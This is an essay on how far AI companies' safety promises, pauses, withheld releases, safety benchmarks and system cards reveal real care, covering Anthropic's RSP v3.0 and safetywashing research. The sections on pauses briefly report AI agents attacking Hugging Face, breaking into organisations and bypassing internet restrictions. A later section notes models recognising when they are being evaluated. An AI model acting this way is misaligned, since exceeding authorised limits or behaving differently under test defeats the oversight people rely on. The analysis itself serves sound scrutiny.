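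This works only if both companies expect to keep their word. Suppose instead that a company can rewrite its policy just before it would have to pause, at a cost of $25 million in bad publicity. The promise then costs the careless company only $5 million on average, so that company also gains by making it. The signal's value therefore depends on how much a company loses by changing the promise, as well as by breaking it.

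AI companies do seem to be rewarded for looking careful. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to please Anthropic. Competitors could also adopt something that looks like the practice to a job applicant instead of the practice itself.

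### From one framework to many

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its policy. Anthropic (2026) counts it as a success that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and not to develop one further if the risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

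Governments encouraged such promises. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including outside testing and protection of model weights, and other companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on the public evidence that they had kept their promises. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their weights. Some of them may have had good security, but they gave outsiders no evidence of it.

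At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By late 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including some that had signed after Seoul.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and even a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52%. The standard was demanding for such a young industry, so the low scores don't show that the companies acted in bad faith. High scores wouldn't have shown that they were safe either, because the study graded documents and not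 conduct, a limitation it shares with the audits of Responsible Care.

Publishing a framework soon became a legal duty for many of these companies. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that call for one, and Anthropic says the principles behind the voluntary frameworks helped shape those rules. This may be good for safety, but when the law requires a framework, outsiders can't tell from its existence which companies would have written one voluntarily. To learn how much a company cares about safety, they have to look at what its framework commits it to.

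### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and that it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

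Those conditions limit how far OpenAI can loosen its promise, and receivers would at least learn from the public acknowledgement that the promise had changed. But OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions. And if two companies both have such a clause, one careless release by a third can loosen both their promises.

Google DeepMind had made a similar change in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In its first framework, published the same month, Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a "critical" risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), both companies have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, as have OpenAI and Anthropic. The index also credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation,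 models that pursue goals of their own and models used only inside the company, and Meta with describing threats in more detail and adding provisions on loss of control. A framework can therefore cover more dangers while its promise to pause gets weaker, and a reader who judged it by its thoroughness could miss the change.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic made the most thorough revision in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. The table compares this version with the earlier ones.

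| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Don't train or deploy the model | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Standard for more capable models | Required levels of safeguards, with ASL-4 and above largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is low, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Plans for new safeguards | Requirements | Public goals that Anthropic grades and may change |
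| Reports | From 2024, reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside review | From 2024, input from outside experts | A full public review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information |

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the speed of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

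This leaves out the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models and each independently has a 70% chance of taking strong precautions. The chance that all four do so is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Even if they all did, Anthropic would need strong evidence about each of them, and companies keep much of their safety work secret. The promise would therefore seldom require Anthropic to pause.

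Anthropic has other duties even when its promise to delay doesn't apply. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other developers already create, it must explain the comparison in its Risk Report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must both approve the report. Outsiders can learn more from such a report than from a promise alone, if the company is candid.

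In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Every company has this freedom, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the clarification about how Anthropic will behave.

### A campaign group grades the companies

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has graded AI companies' safety practices since 2024. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the areas to get each company's overall score out of 4.3.

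| Company | Grade for safety frameworks | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C− | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

The top four companies all have safety frameworks, but so does xAI, which scored lower overall than two Chinese companies without one. According to the index, xAI's procedures don't link crossing a threshold to a decision about releasing the model. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu, had not published a framework two years later. The index also recommends that Mistral, another signatory, publish a full one.

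The reviewers accused the leading companies of changing the terms of their promises to pause, which they said had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, went further in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Version 3.0 contains no such statement, and it requires Anthropic to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks and to develop safeguards whatever its competitors do. But Russell is right that the policy no longer rules out releasing a model whose safeguards fall short of what Anthropic recommends.

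The publisher isn't neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Some indicators also reward companies for agreeing or cooperating with the institute. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, which the institute organised, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls.

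Anyone can check the accusation about promises to pause by comparing the documents, without having to trust the reviewers. The grades are harder to interpret. Reviewers could weight the indicators in each area as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. Frameworks also count for only a sixth of the overall score. Anthropic has a C+, the same as in the previous edition, although it gave up its main promise in between.

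### Learning or lowering the bar

One of Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do research on the most advanced models. Another reason is that Anthropic found its thresholds less clear than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that newer models are available by the time the trials end.

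Some safeguards may also be out of reach for a single company. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND says that protecting model weights from the most capable governments is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intended spirit of the policy.

It deserves some credit for that choice. A company that had quietly written an easy ASL-4 would have kept the old promise in name, and outsiders would have gone on trusting it. By withdrawing the promise openly and publishing its reasons, Anthropic let them adjust. (The policy did keep its name, so people who remember only the name may still credit it with the old promise.)

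In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, argued that companies should publish rough commitments soon and improve them with experience, because the science of testing models was immature and AI was advancing too fast to wait. On this view, everyone should have expected a revision. If companies are punished for every change, they will either promise nothing or keep rules they know are bad.

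Critics answer that expecting changes in detail is different from expecting the company to drop its main promise. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when others made equivalent commitments, the policy could have said so from the start. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* supports the critics' reading, since it describes the original policy as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't implement adequate safeguards in time. Version 1.0 did warn that the framework would evolve, but a reader in 2023 could reasonably have taken this to mean better tests and clearer thresholds.

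The damage may extend beyond Anthropic. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, some outsiders concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. People are then less likely to believe a company that might have kept its word, much as they were less likely to believe careful chemical companies after the accident at Bhopal.

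A company's revisions could help show whether it has learned something or has redefined its promise to suit itself. A company that learns should sometimes find that its old rules were too weak. Anthropic's record here is mixed. In 2024 it added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, and in 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews. But in May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, it excluded more kinds of insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the dangers in question didn't mainly come from employees stealing a model.

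In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic reported four ways in which it had fallen short, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic also reported that some tests hadn't been designed to provide the required safety margin, and it relaxed that requirement because it thought the science wasn't ready. It judged that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk, which seems believable for a delay of three days. A company that reports its own lapses gives outsiders useful information, but they should notice when its usual remedy for missing a requirement is to loosen it.

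The timing of a change can also be informative. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later. A company might well rewrite its rules as a threshold came near because it was learning from experience and had only then discovered how vague the threshold was, or because it wanted to avoid the consequences of crossing it.

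It is more useful to ask what a company learned and whether anyone else can check it. RAND's judgment about security comes from outside the company, and other researchers can examine the ambiguous biology tests. But Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise, the argument about competitors, was a forecast. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen". The forecast may be right, but two and a half years with the policy hadn't tested it.

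The best evidence would come from applying the old and new standards side by side, as when Euro NCAP tested the Alfa Romeo Giulietta again under later rules. Version 3.0 goes some way towards this. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to state whether it thinks it has crossed the thresholds in its industry recommendations, and whether it meets the corresponding standards. If the company regularly admits to falling short, readers can go on judging it by a strict standard. If it never does, even as its models become much more capable, readers should suspect that the standard has become easier to meet.

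Readers can also check the new public goals. One was to build an internal system that would find ways around Anthropic's biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company achieved this on 6 October 2026, almost three months before its deadline. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, as members of Responsible Care once did. But it keeps the original wording and target date on its website, so it couldn't change the goal afterwards without readers noticing.

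### Withheld releases

Costly acts may be better evidence of care than promises. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic, including version 3.0 and its huge spending on computing power. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list, which included strict filters on biology questions, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a delay in releasing the model Mythos. thezvi agrees that these choices were expensive for Anthropic, but thinks that in several cases other considerations left it little choice.

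AI companies have been withholding models since 2019. In February of that year OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write fluent paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost few sales by waiting because it had no products at the time, and the delay brought it a lot of press coverage. Many researchers thought the danger was exaggerated. They couldn't test this until they had the model, but anyone could see that OpenAI was holding it back.

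Anthropic's first delay was more expensive and less visible. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic didn't release Claude to the public until March 2023. In its paper on costly signals, CSET discussed this as an example of instalment costs, because Anthropic kept losing potential customers while it waited. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to favour a competitor.

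The delay was a poor signal partly because hardly anyone outside the industry knew of it while it was happening. Anthropic described its decision publicly in March 2023, when it was about to sell the product. It's also hard to know how much Anthropic thought it was giving up, because nobody had yet seen how popular a chatbot could be. But the secrecy makes it unlikely that the company delayed Claude for publicity.

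On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview and announced that it would not release the model to the public, according to *The Deferral Trap*, an article from the University of Maryland. Anthropic gave selected partners access so that they could repair their software before others had models with similar abilities. The Future of Life Institute says that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and could exploit them for less than $50 a run.

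Amodei later wrote that by holding Mythos back from February to June, Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," an estimate quoted in Tech Trenches' critical newsletter article *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the loss, but four months without general sales of its best model must have been expensive. The partners could also check for themselves whether the model was dangerous, which nobody had been able to do with GPT-2 at first.

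The announcement was still excellent advertising, because customers who hear that a model is too good at hacking to release also learn that it is very capable. But a commercial motive doesn't mean that the company invented the danger. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* finds the cautious roll-out justified, and reports that users apparently got around the safeguards on the public version soon after its release. A shorter delay would also have worked as advertising, so the months of lost sales are better evidence of care than the announcement.

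Some restricted releases are weak evidence of a company's caution because the company didn't really make the decision. In June 2026 OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations approved by the federal government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says this reportedly happened at the government's request, and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes pressure from the Trump administration. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. A customer who saw only the restricted release could easily have mistaken it for voluntary caution.

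### Pauses after incidents

Two months later OpenAI did pause some of its training, after discovering in July 2026 that a large group of its AI agents, which work on long tasks by themselves, had probably attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

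OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the pause covered all other training and testing of the company's most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

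A pause tells outsiders less when it follows a public incident, because a careless company would probably pause too. Suppose that 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would stop training after an attack like the one on Hugging Face. An outsider who began by thinking a company equally likely to be careful or careless should then raise the chance that it is careful only to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%

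Now suppose that 30% of careful companies and 5% of careless ones would pause even if no incident had occurred. Seeing such a pause should raise the chance that the company is careful to 86%. These percentages are guesses, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on the exact figures.

How a company pauses can still be informative. OpenAI's September pause was broad and open-ended, since the company said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra also looks more like caution than advertising, because few customers want a model that exceeds its authority. But it may have been an ordinary commercial decision not to sell a faulty product. Outsiders would learn more if a company shelved a model its customers wanted.

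### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had delayed by at least six weeks the pre-training of its next model, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He said no incident had caused the pause. The essay was the second part of one he had written in September calling for slower AI development, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the central paragraph, in which Amodei says the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what its developers intend.

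Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead and delays by six weeks gives up almost half its lead if its competitors don't slow down too. That is a real sacrifice that version 3.0 didn't clearly require. The delay also suggests that a company can sometimes manage to pause alone, at least for a few weeks.

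Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. Moving senior engineers off their usual work is expensive, and a company can't easily fake it because hundreds of employees would know.

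The delay itself is much harder to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, that nobody will see training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in its share prospectus, which it filed on 26 October. The newsletter's author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of the delay than the more widely reported essay.

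Anthropic released its commercial products on time, including new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay, so the delay doesn't seem to have alarmed investors. But a major stock index added the company that same day, which forced some funds to buy, and Tech Trenches admits that nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused.

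Shortly before this, Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Swedish news site Techkoll in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). A company that used its framework only to reassure people would have had good reason to wait a few weeks. But investors may take news that a model has become dangerously capable as a sign that it will sell.

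Amodei also promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. According to Mathur, he wants a law that would make all leading developers wait 60 to 90 days. These positions are consistent if he would accept a longer wait only when competitors must accept it too, and the same reasoning produced version 3.0. But the voluntary rule exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work. Much of the research that makes a model easier to control also makes it more useful, so outsiders would need the company's internal records to know whether the rule had any effect.

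Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. An extension would cost the company more than the original six weeks. Outsiders could better judge what it meant if Anthropic had first published the security standard it was waiting to meet.

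## Safety test scores and system cards of AI models

Nobody outside Anthropic could see whether its next training run really started late, but anyone can read how its models score on safety tests. Although scores seem harder to fake than promises, because researchers can put the same questions to every model, a model can score better without its developer taking any more care. Presenting such a result as progress on safety is one form of what critics call safetywashing.

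### The word and the objection to it

The essay *Safetywashing* proposed the term on the forum LessWrong in 2022, by analogy with greenwashing. Its main example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California but many millions on television advertisements about it. One reader replied that people working on AI ethics had already used the term in 2018, so the essay may have spread it rather than coined it.

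The essay's author feared that as AI safety attracted more money and attention, more people would have a reason to make their projects look safer than they were. One new company, for example, wanted to train AI models to operate every kind of software, and described this as the "safest path to general intelligence". Other forum writers worried that a company that gets unearned credit for safety has less reason to do actual safety work.

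Critics of the term "safetywashing" objected that safety has no agreed measure, whereas anyone with the right data can compare an oil company's advertisements with its carbon emissions. Some researchers count reducing sexist answers as safety work, while others think it distracts from preventing catastrophes. If each group can accuse the other of safetywashing, the word becomes an insult for people with different priorities.

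This is a good objection to using the word broadly. It is weaker when the accusation is that a company has presented a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, because researchers can measure general ability fairly well and check whether a safety score measures anything beyond it.

### Which safety tests follow general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues made the first systematic check of this kind in *Safetywashing* (2024), a paper with the same title as the essay. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model.

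Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, so this single number captured about 71% of the variation in scores across all 12. Ren and colleagues used it as each model's capability score, which ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark, reversing the scale where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. The correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical, 0 if unrelated and −1 if reversed. Pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capability test. They called anything below 0.4 low.

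| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises what people consider wrong | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
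| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to whether its scores would. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern moral behaviour, but more capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether they recognise wrongdoing, and worse on MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether they avoid it.

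A high correlation doesn't prove that capability causes the higher safety score. The richest companies might train the most capable models and also do the most safety work. We can test this explanation with base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained to be helpful assistants. Developers do much of their safety work in that later training. Among base models, TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability, so safety training can't be the main explanation for the correlation on that benchmark.

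A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is any good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores wouldn't correlate with capability either.

### A calibration score that rewards accuracy

Calibration, one of the measures in the study, shows how a safety score can improve just because a model knows more. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. This matters for safety because users need to know which answers to double-check.

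Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. For a model that always states the same confidence, the score has two parts:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

The first part is the calibration error. The second depends only on how often the model is right. Suppose we test three models on the same questions.

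| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration part | Accuracy part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| New | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| New and overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.098 |

The old model and the new one are both perfectly calibrated, but the new one scores much better because it answers more questions correctly. The overconfident model is wrong ten times as often as its stated confidence implies, yet it still scores much better than the old model. A company that replaced the old model with the overconfident one could truthfully announce a large improvement in a standard calibration score, even though users would have more reason to distrust the model's stated confidence.

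Across real chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and calibration error measured separately. The Brier score works well for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, because accuracy stays about the same. It is misleading for comparing different models, and published scores don't come with a warning about this.

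### When capability does make a model safer

A safety score that improves with capability can still measure safety accurately. A model that understands instructions better will probably make fewer accidental mistakes, which helps a hospital whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept this. They expect later models to improve anyway on real safety properties that follow capability, and they advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve.

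A high TruthfulQA score may help a customer choose a model, but it is weak evidence of how careful the developer is. Similarly, a large ferry is steadier in rough seas than a small one, and passengers who get seasick are right to prefer it. But an operator that buys a large ferry to carry more cars hasn't shown that it takes any more care.

Greater capability also brings new dangers, which is why the biosecurity figure in the table is so strongly negative. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. Evaluators might judge GPT-5 less safe because it could help design a weapon, which GPT-2 can't do. A company can therefore report better truthfulness and calibration scores for a model that could do more harm than its predecessor.

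### Later studies

Many of the 26 models in the 2024 study were small and all are now old, so the findings may not hold for other models. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same label rank models in the same order. Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlations between tests with the same label were often near zero or negative. The pattern was similar for models released before and after October 2024.

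These safety tests may disagree because words such as "bias" cover several different things. Desai and colleagues don't treat the disagreement as proof that the tests are badly made, but a reader who knows only that a model "scored well on bias" can't predict how it would do on another bias test.

Accuracy on BBQ, the best-known bias test, depends partly on how well a model reasons. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to pick which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings for accuracy on BBQ resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. In recent commercial releases, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score the company reports.

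BBQ also has questions where the passage does give the answer, which its creators included for comparison. Ren and colleagues found that scores on these questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, against −0.37 for the ambiguous questions. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported scores on the unambiguous questions as a safety result. BBQ's creators had explained how to use the test properly, but they could not make companies use it that way.

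Developers can also raise some scores by making a model worse in another way. In the study by Desai and colleagues, models that refused more harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. A company that publishes only the refusal rate for harmful requests can raise it by making its model refuse more of everything, so readers need to see both rates.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined tests for AI agents. In one of these tests, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides whether each is safe or unsafe. The headline score, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so it gets

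F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That is higher than five of the 21 real models scored, although all five could to some extent tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Another test, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe. Of the 18 models tested on all three main tests, the safest on AgentHarm was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was among the weakest on hard science questions. On R-Judge, it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. Its AgentHarm score alone doesn't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or couldn't do them.

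The opposite pattern, in which more capable agents look less safe, may also be real. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes reports from several groups that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own. The paper relies on results reported by the benchmarks' creators and did not repeat their tests.

Correlations like these can change a lot depending on which models are tested. Among the first seven models that Wang and colleagues tested, those that did better on AgentHarm did worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. The 2024 figures come from 26 models, which is still a fairly small sample, so small differences between the benchmarks deserve little weight.

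Some safety scores seem to measure more than ability. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores on AgentHarm and scores on a separate test of whether models help with harmful requests when users try to get around their safeguards. The plausible range was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and the researchers ran each model only once. But they also found that models with similar knowledge differed in safety depending on which company made them, as we would expect if developers' choices affect safety and some tests can detect the effect.

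Over time, tests also stop distinguishing better models from worse ones. Desai and colleagues had to set aside four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model scored hardly better than the median one. Car-testing organisations solve this problem by introducing harder tests. A good result is also less informative if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models often can.

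### How system cards became standard

Companies usually publish their safety scores in a system card, a report that comes out with a new model. A typical card describes the model's known faults, how it responds to harmful requests, the safeguards the company has added, and tests for dangerous abilities such as helping to make weapons. Some also explain why the company decided the model was safe enough to release.

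System cards grew out of the model card, which a group of researchers, mostly at Google, proposed in 2019 as a short document on what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. OpenAI published a much longer system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. That July, several AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to publish reports on their significant new models. Since January 2026, a California law has required developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each one they release.

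Most leading companies now publish cards, so readers may learn more from a missing or late card than from one published on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing that first release as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Midjourney, which makes image generators, shared no information about its models' risks or what it does to reduce them.

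Google's and OpenAI's explanations may have been sincere, and a less capable model does need less testing, but each company decided for itself what counted as a full release or a frontier model. A late card can be accurate and still be of little use to people who had to decide before it was published whether to use the model.

### Transparency scores over time

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI companies disclose. Its 100 indicators range from training data and energy use to government contracts. Only ten are in the two groups on risks and on the safeguards in the model itself, so the total score is a poor guide to the quality of a system card. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a dangerous model.

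| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Company reports for seven, researchers' own searches for six |

Part of the rise in disclosure in 2024 came from a change in method. Companies could submit information that they hadn't published before, and on average they disclosed something new on about 17 indicators. Readers gained from this, but the new information came from companies answering a questionnaire, so the rise and later fall don't necessarily show that companies opened up and then became secretive again.

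The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret. The researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them stricter, and they scored four companies for the first time. Those four, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged only 21.5 points. Without them, the average for 2025 would have been

(13 × 40.69 − 4 × 21.5) / 9 = 49

so the newcomers account for about half of the 17-point drop. The remaining nine points reflect some mixture of stricter indicators, the departure of five companies from the 2024 list and less disclosure. When the Brazilian magazine Exame reported the fall in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), it put the drop in the headline and the warning about changed criteria near the end.

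Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. To measure the change properly, someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures by the 2024 indicators.

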